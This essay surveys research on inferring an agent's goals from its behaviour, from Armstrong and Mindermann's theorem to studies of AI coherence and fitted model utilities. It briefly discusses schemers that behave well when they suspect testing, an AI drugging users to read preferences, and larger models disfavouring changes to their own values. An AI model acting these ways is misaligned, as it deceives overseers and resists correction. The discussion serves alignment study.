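Take the first seven days of a month. The machine makes paperclips on days 1, 3, 5 and 7 and destroys them on days 2, 4 and 6. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three pairs that fit any policy, which they call degenerate because each is built directly from the policy. For the machine they look like this:

| Planner | Reward function | Machine's total reward for the week |
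|---|---|---|
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest reward that day | 1 for whatever the machine does that day, 0 for the other action | 7, the highest possible |
| Reverse greedy: takes the action with the lowest reward that day | −1 for whatever the machine does that day, 0 for the other action | −7, the lowest possible |
| Indifferent: follows the machine's schedule whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | 0, the only possible total |

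With the greedy planner, the machine is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what it does, much like a machine with Shah's utility function over whole histories. With the reverse greedy planner, it fails as badly as possible at getting what it wants. With the indifferent planner, it acts without wanting anything.

The constrained-agent description is another pair of planner and reward function compatible with the behaviour. Its reward function gives 1 for making paperclips and −1 for destroying them every day. Its planner is greedy on odd days and reverse greedy on even days, as if a relay swapped the signals on even days without the machine detecting it.

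A second pair of reward function and planner produces the same behaviour. The reward function is reversed, so the machine gets 1 for destroying paperclips and −1 for making them. The planner is also reversed, so the relay swaps the signals on odd days instead. The machine still makes paperclips on days 1, 3, 5 and 7, but under this description it prefers to destroy them and acts against that preference four times a week.

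### Why the simplest explanation doesn't settle it

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. The message-length criterion applies the same idea to goals. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They then showed that the degenerate pairs are almost as simple as any compatible pair can be:

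1. Take the simplest pair that fits the policy. Running its planner on its reward function produces the policy, so a program for the policy needs only a few more instructions than a program for this pair.
2. With the policy in hand, a few more instructions produce a degenerate pair. For example, "give 1 if the action is what the policy would choose, and 0 otherwise" defines the reward function, and the greedy planner is a short loop that compares the rewards of the available actions.
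3. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest pair of all.

The twin with the opposite reward function is even easier to construct, because it only needs a minus sign in front of the planner and another in front of the reward function. Any pair an observer proposes therefore has a twin of about the same length in which the agent wants the opposite.

Both results depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which a favourite pair takes one character to write and every other pair takes millions. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward function or reversing both, can be written as short programs. Most ordinary languages should meet this condition.

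Counting running time as well as length does not exclude all the degenerate pairs. The indifferent planner runs the policy only once, so it is as fast as the policy itself. The greedy planner runs the whole policy twice to choose between two actions, once to find the reward for each. But it can be nearly as fast as the policy if it can read the reward function's code, detect that the code just checks the policy, and run the policy directly.

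Limiting the length of the planner alone doesn't help, because the greedy planner is already very short. Limiting the reward function alone doesn't help either, because a reward of zero is even shorter. Requiring the two parts to have similar lengths also fails, because one can use the indifferent planner in some situations and the greedy planner in the rest, and so divide the length between planner and reward function in any proportion.

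The results about the degenerate pairs and the twins are proved. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with supporting arguments, that the pair people would find reasonable is much more complex than the simplest one. They were writing about human behaviour, where a reasonable pair has to include the size of each bias. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what people want would have to separate each person's taste for each product from the influence of the digits.

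Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that behaviour doesn't settle many of these judgements. Americans and Indians explain the same actions differently. People disagree about which choices in a well-known gambling puzzle are rational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. If the reasonable pair depends on who is judging, it contains information that the policy lacks. People have tried for thousands of years to find a simple theory of human rationality and haven't succeeded, which is some evidence that there isn't one.

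### The price of a wrong guess

Suppose the engineer has a robot run the press and the shredder for seven days on the machine's behalf, and the robot tries to earn the machine as much reward as possible. The robot's regret is the reward the best schedule would have earned minus the reward the robot earns. If the machine gets 1 each day for one action and −1 for the other, the best schedule earns 7 and the worst earns −7, so the largest possible regret is 14.

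The robot knows the machine's policy, but that policy is compatible with every reward function. Whatever fixed schedule the robot follows, under some reward function the opposite action is better every day, and the robot's regret is 14. If the robot chooses by tossing a fair coin each morning, its expected regret is at most 7, and no other method guarantees less.

Armstrong and Mindermann take the general version of this result from earlier work by Everitt and others on agents that see a corrupted version of their reward. Whatever policy a helper follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the largest possible. So a helper that knows everything about an agent's behaviour, but assumes nothing about its rationality, can't guarantee a better result than flipping a coin. This bound applies to the worst case. To estimate how likely that case is, the helper would have to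 start with some belief about which planners are likely.

### Locks, threats and higher stakes

Offering the machine a lock, doubling the stakes or pointing a gun at someone does not get around the theorem. Each test reveals more than ordinary behaviour does, but the machine's responses are part of the policy the engineer already knows.

Suppose the machine refuses a lock for its shredder. If it wanted paperclips and its planner's only defect were a known fault on even days, it would buy the lock, so the refusal rules out that combination of preference and planner. But the machine might still want paperclips if its planner has the fault on even days and also misjudges locks. If the engineer concludes that the machine wants paperclips destroyed on even days, she must think that a planner with two unrelated defects is less plausible than a strange preference. That assumption may well be sensible,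 but it doesn't come from the machine's behaviour.

Caplan's test also assumes that a threat changes only what an alcoholic has to gain or lose, not his ability to act on his preferences. Sripada assumes a planner that has to block urges one by one, so resisting for a few minutes at gunpoint is little evidence that someone could resist for the rest of the day. Both accounts fit a man who stops drinking when someone threatens him and starts again later.

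Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a more extreme case. An AI can either leave a person alone or use drugs or brain surgery to make them pursue a new goal. The person's policy covers what they do in both cases, and three descriptions fit it:

- The person is rational throughout, and their reward function includes the new goal wherever the AI has intervened.
- The AI has overridden the person's rationality, but by coincidence they still do exactly what they want.
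- The person wants what they always wanted, and the AI has forced them to act against it.

Most people would choose the last description without hesitation. An AI that chose the first could drug its users, watch them buy a product and conclude that they liked it.

### Whether simplicity could still be enough

A critic argued in 2019 that Occam's razor might be sufficient after all. Every degenerate pair contains the policy as a component, and perhaps the shortest program for the policy is one that runs the reasonable planner on the reasonable reward function. Each degenerate pair would then contain the reasonable pair and be slightly longer, so a search that tried the shortest programs first would find the reasonable pair before any degenerate one.

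If each extra bit halves a pair's initial probability, a pair that is 20 bits longer than another starts out about a million times less likely. So even if the degenerate pairs are shown to be near the minimum length, the claim that an observer would choose one of them still depends on the conjecture that the reasonable pair is much longer.

The critic also thought that the same argument would show that Occam's razor can't help us find the laws of physics, which few philosophers of science would accept. Physicists explain events by combining laws of nature with the universe's initial state. One could instead suppose that the universe began as an empty void, with a single law that lists everything that will ever happen. This explanation is also built from the data and is nearly as short as the best one.

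A defender of the paper replied that the reasonable pair takes more information to describe. It implies a particular bias in each situation, such as how far the social security digits distort a price, while the degenerate pairs imply either no bias or the same total failure everywhere. A program that produces both the policy and those biases should be longer than one that produces only the policy, unless the biases can be calculated simply from the policy. The critic answered that whether they can was the question in dispute, because a short program for the policy might already contain everything needed to calculate them.

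The critic is right that the paper leaves this open, and the answer may differ between systems. If engineers build a paperclip machine from a short goal file and a general planning program, the shortest description of its policy may well contain the same two parts. Nobody designed the human brain that way, and the critic also suspected that the simplest account of human behaviour would have many components and that people would argue about which ones are preferences.

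A separate difficulty is that a machine pursuing a goal behaves the same as one that has the opposite goal and always acts against it. A program that picks the option with the highest "value" is not clearly simpler or more complex than one that picks the option with the lowest "badness". To say that the machine wants more paperclips, we have to assume that planners generally raise reward instead of lowering it. This assumption is short and hard to doubt, but it doesn't come from the machine's behaviour.

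### Deciding what counts as a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative because they concern what an agent has reason to do and which of its actions count as mistakes. People judge one another's preferences all the time and often agree, so they must share many such assumptions.

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give examples of normative assumptions: if someone is red in the face and shouting insults at you, they are probably angry, and this is not a good thing; moral values matter more than preferences about taste. A machine given only data on what people do could not infer these assumptions, even though they seem too obvious to state. They compare learning human preferences to machine learning in which people have to label at least some of the data, with the normative assumptions as the labels.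 They think a full list of assumptions would be far too long to write by hand, so programmers would have to try some, check the system's conclusions and correct it.

*Learning (meta-)preferences* proposes leaving many of these judgements to the person whose preferences are in question. It starts with revealed preferences and corrects them for biases, but counts something as a bias only if the person would regard it as one. Someone who puts off a task and wishes they didn't has a bias, as does someone who is prejudiced and would rather not be.

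Telling irrationality from strange preferences requires knowing several levels of a person's preferences. A diner might want unavailable dishes to have no influence on his order, and so be annoyed if he switches from apple pie to blueberry when the waitress mentions cherry. But he might also take the second-largest piece of cake to avoid looking greedy, and he wouldn't want anyone to correct that. An AI would have to know that he approves of this exception to his rule.

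By this standard, the paperclip machine's shredding is a fault if the machine would call it one. But the machine's answer when asked is also part of its policy. It might say it wants paperclips because it does, or because someone programmed it to say so whenever asked. We need another normative assumption to treat the answer as sincere.

The purpose of the description also matters. Someone who already knows an agent's policy doesn't need Dennett's intentional stance to predict its behaviour. The essay *preferences as an instinctive stance* contrasts that stance with a "preference stance", which we take towards people in order to find out what they want and satisfy it. An engineer who only needs to know when the shredder will run doesn't have to choose a pair, but one who wants to help the machine does.

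### Evidence from inside the agent

The theorem concerns observers who know only the policy. Someone who can also see how the agent reaches its decisions has more evidence, as Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate with a game of poker. Alice has a very strong hand, and Bob can beat her only if he holds two particular cards. He is unlikely to have them, but he has been playing with great confidence. Alice could fold and let him take the pot, but she matches his bet.

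Alice may want to win the money and think that Bob probably doesn't have the two cards. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has them. The two goals are opposite in this hand, but both lead to the same action.

Suppose we can read the program that Alice follows. One possible program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and matches the bet if the chance is above one half. Another estimates it from Bob's behaviour and matches the bet if the chance is below one half. With the first program Alice wants the money, and with the second she wants Bob to win.

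This works only if the parts of the program are what they seem to be. A programmer could label a variable "chance of winning" and store something else in it, and a brain has no labels. We would have to work out what each part represents from how it responds to the cards and to Bob, and from what happens when it changes. Similarly, if the engineer finds a component in the paperclip machine that cancels shredder starts, she has good evidence that the machine has a goal which the shredding frustrates, but she first has to establish that the component does this.

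### The puzzle-solver who gives up

We can avoid all these difficulties by assuming that the agent is rational, as the essayist proposed for AI systems. This assumption does more harm when an AI makes it about people. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an AI and a person work together to maximise the person's reward, which only the person knows. The AI learns about the reward from the person's actions, and in the basic version it assumes that the person acts optimally.

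Suppose a woman wants to solve a mathematical puzzle but can't do it without a hint. The AI knows the solution. She works on the puzzle for a while and gives up. The AI assumes that a person who wanted the solution would have found it, so it concludes that she doesn't want it. If giving hints takes the AI even a little effort, it won't give her one. This can happen even if the AI knows the puzzle is too hard for her, because it still interprets her behaviour as if she could have solved it.

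We can put invented numbers on this mistake. At first the AI thinks there is a 50% chance that she wants the solution. If everyone who wants the solution finds it, her giving up reduces this to 0%. But suppose 95% of people who want the solution would give up without a hint, as would everyone who doesn't want it. The correct probability is then

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 1) ≈ 49%

So her giving up is almost no evidence about what she wants. If the solution is worth 10 to someone who wants it and giving a hint subtracts 1, giving the hint is worth about 3.9 on average. The AI that assumes she is rational expects to lose 1 by giving a hint, so it doesn't give one.

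In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) measured how much such errors matter by simulating people with eight kinds of bias, such as short-sightedness, excessive optimism and random error, in small artificial environments. They used simulations because nobody can look up a real person's reward function to check the answer. An observer that assumed a systematically biased person was rational apart from random errors could reach worse conclusions than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess.

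More surprisingly, the same experiments showed that a biased person could reveal more about their preferences than a rational one when the observer knew the bias. With 30 observed steps, this was true of seven of the eight biases at some strength. For example, a driver who plans well ahead merges in the same way whether she prefers to go fast or slow. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake on the right if she likes speed and stays in her lane if she doesn't.

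Random errors can help for a similar reason. A perfectly rational agent always takes the better of two options, so we can't tell from its choices whether that option is better by 1 or by 2. Some agents, such as the one with a penalty on information processing, make fewer mistakes when the difference is larger. An observer who knows this about an agent can work out the size of the difference from its rate of mistakes.

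These results are compatible with the theorem because the observer already knew the planner. But the observer didn't need to know it exactly. Chan and colleagues found some evidence that assuming the right kind of bias, even with the wrong strength, gave better results than assuming random error. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) derived mathematically exactly how far a person can depart from each of the standard models of behaviour before using that model leads to false conclusions about the reward.

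### Agents, devices and the list of goals

Assumptions about planners and goals also allow an observer to calculate whether a system has goals at all. Orseau and colleagues tested their comparison of agents and devices on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device follows a table that gives its next move for each combination of its last move and what is in front of it. An agent heads for one of the balloons and makes mistakes at some fixed rate. Stated as odds, the results were:

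| What the triangle did | More likely to be | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | a device | over 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | an agent | about 900 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | an agent | about 100,000 to 1 |
| Headed for one balloon, then went to another | an agent, if agents can change goals | about 700 trillion to 1 |
| The same path | a device, if agents can't change goals | about a trillion to 1 |
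| Moved at random for 100 steps | a device | about 12 to 1 |

The triangle that took 66 steps was inefficient, but it still counted as an agent because a simple table of moves would rarely have led it to the balloon. The result for the path towards two balloons depends on the observer's assumptions about agents. Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals but gave each change a low probability, which fell over time.

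We can apply the same formulas to thirty days of the paperclip machine's behaviour, comparing a device that chooses each action by looking only at its last one with an agent that wants either a full shelf or an empty one. The odds are about 10 million to 1 that the machine is a device. Two rules, "after making, destroy" and "after destroying, make", predict nearly everything it does, while an agent with either goal would make a mistake every other day. Allowing the agent to change goals hardly helps, because it would have to change them every night.

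If the observer adds a third possible goal, "make paperclips on odd days and destroy them on even days", and gives all three the same initial probability, the odds become about 5 to 1 that the machine is an agent. Only the observer's list of goals has changed. If the observer had initially given the third goal a tenth of that probability, they would again conclude that the machine is probably a device.

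### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replaced the choice between agent and device with a score. The score is how much better we can predict a system's actions by supposing that it pursues a given goal, with some level of competence, than by guessing at random. For a single decision, it is

average log(probability that the best-fitting model gave to the action) − log(1 ÷ number of actions)

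Their example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and can go either way. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting model gives this a probability of 80%, and the score is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. If it always goes towards the cheese, the score is 0.69, the highest possible for a choice between two actions.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 for the goal of getting cheese, because the score measures how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident. As with the twin, reversing both the goal and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give a negative score to systems that do worse than chance, which assumes that agents generally try to get what they want.

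They also noticed that any system without randomness gets the maximum score if its goal is to take the actions it takes. They avoid this by measuring goal-directedness towards other things, such as where the mouse ends up, but someone has to choose those things. The paperclip machine scores 0, like a coin, for the goal of making paperclips every day. For the goal of making them on odd days and destroying them on even days, it scores 0.69 a day, or about 20.8 over thirty days. This high score means little, though, because a record of paperclips made and destroyed on each date is nearly the same as a list of the machine's actions.

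The score can't always separate terminal preferences from instrumental ones either. Suppose a machine makes paperclips only to earn money, and its actions affect its income only through the number of paperclips. MacDermott and colleagues proved that it will score at least as high for goal-directedness towards paperclips as towards money.

Language models raise a further problem, because a model may fail at a task through lack of ability or because it is pursuing something else. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Everitt and others (2025) addressed this by measuring goal-directedness relative to a model's abilities, and found that it differs from task performance. Critiques such as *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) question whether behaviour can support these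 measurements when goals are vague or uncertain, or when several agents interact.

Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, navigate to a goal square on a grid. It made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls, as one would expect from limited ability. When a locked door blocked the way, it always fetched the key and reached the goal. The researchers then removed the door and left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of its attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67% of the time.

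The counts fit two descriptions. The model might have a weak terminal preference for keys, or it might want only to reach the goal and sometimes mistake the key for something it needs, perhaps because it has seen many games in which keys open doors. An observer could test the second description by telling the model plainly that the key is useless, but if the model kept collecting keys, it might want them or might have ignored what it was told.

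Arghal and colleagues therefore also trained probes, small programs that read information from a network's internal activity, to recover what the model represented about the grid. They found a map with the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with it. A move that looks like a mistake on the real grid may therefore be sensible on the map, in which case the model has the right goal but a false belief about positions on the grid.

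## Whether more capable AI systems act more consistently

GPT-OSS-20B, the model that went out of its way to get useless keys, is small, and a larger model might have left them alone. If AI systems in general make fewer such mistakes as they become more capable, the essayist's assumption that an AI is rational would become a prediction about capable systems rather than a convention. Odd behaviour in a weak system could come from its preferences or its limits, but a very capable system would lack most of those limits, so any remaining oddity would be evidence of strange preferences.

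### Why capable systems might become coherent

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro predicted that AI systems would act more consistently as they became more capable. An agent with conflicting preferences wastes resources. In a money pump, for example, it pays for a series of trades that leaves it with what it had at the start. Nearly every goal is easier to reach with more resources, so an agent that can change itself has a reason to find such conflicts and remove them.

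Yudkowsky argued that a powerful AI will look coherent to people, though it may still be incoherent in ways that nobody can spot. If engineers could easily predict that the AI would go round in a circle of trades, then the training or self-revision that made it more capable than they are should already have removed that behavior.

The forecast implies that a capable paperclip machine will replace its faulty relay, check its scanner and stop its preferences from flipping at midnight. But a machine with the date-indexed preference wastes nothing by its own measure, so it will keep shredding on even days. The forecast is about limits and conflicts, and gives no reason to expect a capable AI to want ordinary things.

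The philosopher Elliott Thornley rejected the first step in *There are no coherence theorems*. He pointed out that the theorems people usually cite show that an agent acts as though it were maximising expected utility if its preferences meet certain conditions. It doesn't follow that an agent whose preferences break one of those conditions must end up worse off.

He focused on completeness, the condition that an agent can rank any two outcomes. Suppose a machine prefers 100 paperclips to 90, but has no preference between a box of staples and either amount. This lack of preference differs from a tie, because if the staples tied with 100 paperclips, the machine would have to prefer them to 90. No utility function can represent these preferences, since it would have to give the staples the same number as both amounts of paperclips.

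A trader could offer the machine the staples for its 100 paperclips, and then 90 paperclips for the staples. If it accepts both offers, it has lost ten paperclips for nothing. It can avoid this loss by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up 100 paperclips, it would refuse the 90 and keep the staples, even though its preferences are still incomplete.

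The rule partly supports Omohundro's side. After the first trade, the machine acts as though it preferred staples to 90 paperclips, so over a long series of offers it could look more and more as though it had complete preferences. Even then, the order of the offers would determine which preferences it seemed to have.

### Whether a capable AI needs one fixed goal

In 2022 the blogger nostalgebraist asked why anyone should expect an artificial general intelligence to have a fixed goal. Writers on AI risk often picture an AI with a single terminal goal that never changes and skills that it uses only to serve that goal. nostalgebraist called this a wrapper-mind, because the goal is wrapped around everything else. People are capable without being like this. Someone can take up chess, come to care about it for its own sake, play it very well, and lose interest ten years later.

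One answer is that a mind without a fixed goal will give itself one, for the same reason the changing paperclip machine would freeze its preferences on the 1st. This reasoning doesn't apply to an AI that cares about what its later selves will want or likes being able to change its mind.

Another answer is that useful work requires coherence. In the comments on RobertM's *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, a 2026 critique of a study described below, one reader argued that a data centre full of AI geniuses would have to pursue long, complicated goals together to do anything useful. The reader's argument did not depend on whether their coherence came from larger models, further training or some new design. Another commenter added that AI companies explicitly want systems that stay on course over long periods.

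This is a good reason to expect coherence within a task. But a builder can work in an organised way on a school one year and a prison the next without having a single goal that covers both. Similarly, an AI that works steadily on whatever people give it would meet the companies' needs without being a wrapper-mind.

### The hot mess theory

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) predicted the opposite of Omohundro, that smarter agents tend to behave less coherently. Pursuing only one well-defined goal is a very strong requirement, and he expected it to become harder to meet as a system becomes more intelligent and therefore more complex. He called this the hot mess theory of intelligence.

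He tested the idea with a survey of fifteen people. Four of them drew up a list of 60 machine learning models, living things, well-known people and human institutions. Five others ranked the list by intelligence, and the remaining six ranked it by coherence. None of them knew the hypothesis. In every category, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

The survey collected opinions, and its question about coherence combined several ideas, including how well a single fixed utility function explains an entity's behaviour and how free the entity is of self-undermining behaviour. A commenter on *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case* thought the first idea explains why a thermostat seems more coherent than Google. A company can have many complicated goals without undermining itself. The commenter's example of real incoherence was a person who repeatedly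 makes and abandons the same commitment and never learns from past failures, much like Strotz's spendthrifts.

If the survey respondents mostly had the first idea in mind, they were reporting that intelligent things have complicated preferences, which the strange-preference description allows. Only the second idea conflicts with Omohundro's forecast. The same commenter also suggested that a clever agent might leave some of its conflicts alone because removing them takes effort, and the agent may get more of what it wants by using that effort elsewhere. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* proposes asking how much influence a system has on its surroundings instead of how coherent it is, which is close to the essayist's view that an AI's effects are what matter.

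### Splitting errors into bias and variance

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, 2026) used measurements instead of opinions. The researchers gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into bias and variance. Bias is the error in the model's average behaviour, so it is large when the model makes the same mistake every time. Variance is the scatter around that average.

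error = bias² + variance

incoherence = total variance ÷ total error

In the coding tasks, a program called a unit test checks each part of the model's work. If the model passes a particular test on a share q of its runs, its error on that test is 1 − q, its squared bias is (1 − q)² and its variance is q(1 − q). Here are three invented agents, each with ten tests:

| Agent | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
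|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the same five tests on every run and always fails the others | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Passes each test on half of its runs | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Passes each test on 90% of its runs | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

The third agent is by far the most reliable but also the most incoherent, because the measure depends on how an agent's errors divide, not on how many it makes.

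Hägele and colleagues used multiple-choice questions on graduate-level science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), real software bugs for models to fix (SWE-bench), and questions to models about topics such as their own survival. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). These models all date from 2025, and companies have released much more capable ones since.

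On every task, the models' errors were more incoherent when the models had reasoned for longer or taken more actions. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also divided the runs on each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half was clearly more incoherent, although its accuracy was about the same. In an extreme case, which the researchers picked for its high variance, Sonnet 4 switched between two options on almost every run of a question about being disconnected.

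*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a question may have short plausible arguments for only one answer but longer ones for several. Longer runs would then scatter more, whoever did the reasoning. If this is right, the comparison doesn't show that long reasoning makes a model less coherent. Either way, an engineer should expect more scattered mistakes from the longer runs.

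Other evidence suggests that length alone isn't responsible. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. The researchers think the extra budget may help a model go back and correct itself.

### What happened in larger models

The results for size support neither forecast fully. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Gemma 3 and Llama 3, two other open-weight model families, gave similar results, except that Llama 3 didn't become more incoherent on the hardest general-knowledge questions. Reasoning length predicted incoherence better than model size did.

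Total error fell with model size on both easy and hard questions. Bias fell at a similar rate on both, but variance fell more slowly on the hardest questions. Suppose a larger model cuts squared bias from 0.4 to 0.2 and variance from 0.2 to 0.16. Its error drops from 0.6 to 0.36, but its incoherence, the share of its error that is random, rises from 33% to 44%.

The researchers also trained small networks, of about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues concluded that the networks learned the correct objective faster than they learned to follow it over a long series of steps. This fits the constrained-agent description, in which a system has the right goal but limited control. But the networks were trained only on examples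 of a program heading for the right point, so they had little chance to learn a wrong goal.

With o4-mini on the science questions, averaging several answers reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers and left bias unchanged, which is also what one would expect from a constraint. For example, if squared bias is 0.01 and variance is 0.09, averaging ten answers cuts variance to 0.009 and incoherence from 90% to about 47%, without changing the model's goals. An agent that acts in the world can rarely use this remedy, because it usually can't undo an action and try again.

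### Whether scattered errors mean incoherent goals

Suppose an engineer applies the measure to the alternating paperclip machine, with paperclips every day as the target. She runs it through the same month thirty times. It makes the same errors on the same even days in every run, so all of its error is bias, and its incoherence is 0. She would get this result whether the machine wants to shred, has a faulty relay or follows a timer, so she can't tell from a low score whether the cause is a strange preference or a steady constraint.

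A high score is more informative, because a single stable preference for the wrong thing would normally produce the same error repeatedly. But it doesn't show that the machine lacks goals. Suppose one machine tosses a coin every morning to decide whether to make or shred paperclips, while another tosses a coin at the start of the month and pursues the chosen goal until the end. Both score 0.5, because over many runs each makes paperclips on any given day half of the time, even though the second machine is perfectly consistent within any one month.

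One of the study's authors accepted a version of this point in reply to *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*. They wrote that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name than coherence, and that the study hadn't measured whether the errors within a single run fit together. Hägele and colleagues now call their measure error-incoherence. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure still lumps together kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

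RobertM goes further in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. He objects that the paper's measure rates a broken model that gives the same answer to every question as extremely coherent, and rates a model with a bias of one in a million and a variance of one in a thousand as extremely incoherent. The second model hardly ever misses its target, and RobertM saw no reason to be reassured about what it would pursue. One of the paper's authors replied that when this model did go wrong, its wrong goals would at least differ from one run to the next. That is a fair answer about the model's errors, but it doesn't address the harm the model could do by succeeding when people have given it a harmful target.

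RobertM also complained that the study assumes away schemers, meaning AI systems that hide their real goals. The author replied that a schemer would show up as bias, since it would keep producing the same unwanted outcome. This is true only if the schemer acts on its goal during the test. A schemer that behaved well whenever it suspected it was being tested would not add to bias or variance.

Hägele and colleagues divide bias into a model's average departure from its training objective and the difference between that objective and what its makers intended. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks. They worry that it would come to dominate if makers chose the objective badly, because greater capability shrinks the other errors but not this one. A model that has thoroughly learned the wrong objective has a strange preference. The measurements are therefore mainly evidence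 about constraints, and the researchers' warning about badly chosen objectives is an untested argument.

They also give a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. Of all the ways a complex system could change over time, only a vanishingly small share involve steadily optimising one fixed thing. Manheim's count of incoherent preferences had the same form and the same weakness, since engineers don't pick systems at random. In the discussion of RobertM's critique, the author agreed that nearly every property engineers want is just as rare, but argued that engineers have to work for each one, so we shouldn't assume that a model will become a steady optimiser before it settles on the right goal.

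### Utility functions fitted to a model's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models what they preferred and found that larger models had more coherent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They then asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes, replying only with "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and presented each pair in both orders. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they asked only about the pairs likely to be most informative.

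The models didn't always give the same answer, so the researchers assumed that the utility of each outcome varies randomly around a mean μ with variance σ². The probability that a model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The researchers found the means and variances that best fit the answers, and checked how well these predicted other choices by the same model. The predictions became more accurate as models got larger.

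Circular preferences also became rarer. In the largest models, three outcomes chosen at random formed a cycle less than 1% of the time, compared with 25% for an agent that tosses a coin for each pair. Avoiding cycles is a weak test of having values, though, because a model that preferred whichever outcome had the longer description would never produce one.

Other tests are harder to pass with such a trick. Mazeika and colleagues offered models lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing, and compared the utility of each lottery with the average utility of its possible results. The two were closer in larger models. The researchers also described 20 situations in which one state makes another more likely, such as hard work making a promotion more likely. In larger models, the value of the first state was more nearly proportional to the value of its likely results. This pattern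 disappeared when the descriptions gave unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely.

To test whether the utilities guide what models do elsewhere, the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. In the other cases, a model may have failed to think of its favourite, which is a limit on computation, or its answers to open questions may not come from the fitted utilities.

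### Strange preferences in the fitted utilities

Some of the fitted preferences are strange. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They noted that the model may deny this preference when asked directly. In the essayist's terms, its revealed preferences differ from those it would endorse.

The calculation depends on a fitted curve. For N lives in a given country, the researchers set

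U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is e^(d/a), where d is the difference in b. When a is 1, a rate of ten to one requires a difference of 2.3. If a is only 0.1, because the model's choices hardly respond to the number of lives, a difference of 0.23 is enough. With the variances in the earlier example, a model with that difference would choose the favored country about 59% of the time when the numbers are equal. A tenfold exchange rate could therefore come from a strong preference between countries, or from something closer to a constraint, where the preference is slight but the model's choices hardly respond to the number of lives.

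Mazeika and colleagues also asked models to choose between $1,000 now and various sums up to five years later. Hyperbolic discounting fitted the answers of larger models more closely than those of smaller ones. Since hyperbolic discounters tend to abandon their plans, larger models may be more coherent at any one moment but less coherent over time. The questions can't confirm this, because every choice included money now. Testing whether models reverse their preferences would also require choices between two payments that are both far in the future. The models may also just be repeating how people talk about money.

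One result fits the forecast that capable agents will protect their goals. Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and asked the model to compare these futures with others. The larger the model, the less it favored futures in which its strongest preferences had reversed. They point out that this doesn't mean current models actively resist changes to their values.

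### Answers that depend on the order of the options

A model's stated preference may reflect the wording of a question as much as any underlying preference. Mazeika and colleagues tested this in GPT-4o and its smaller version by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typos, rephrasing the request, changing the labels "A" and "B", and putting the questions after long passages about software. The fitted utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes.

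That shows the answers are not mere noise. But a correlation over a list that runs from asteroids to kayaks can be high even if many close comparisons change, because the asteroid will rank near the bottom under any sensible wording. Findings such as the exchange rates depend much more on close comparisons.

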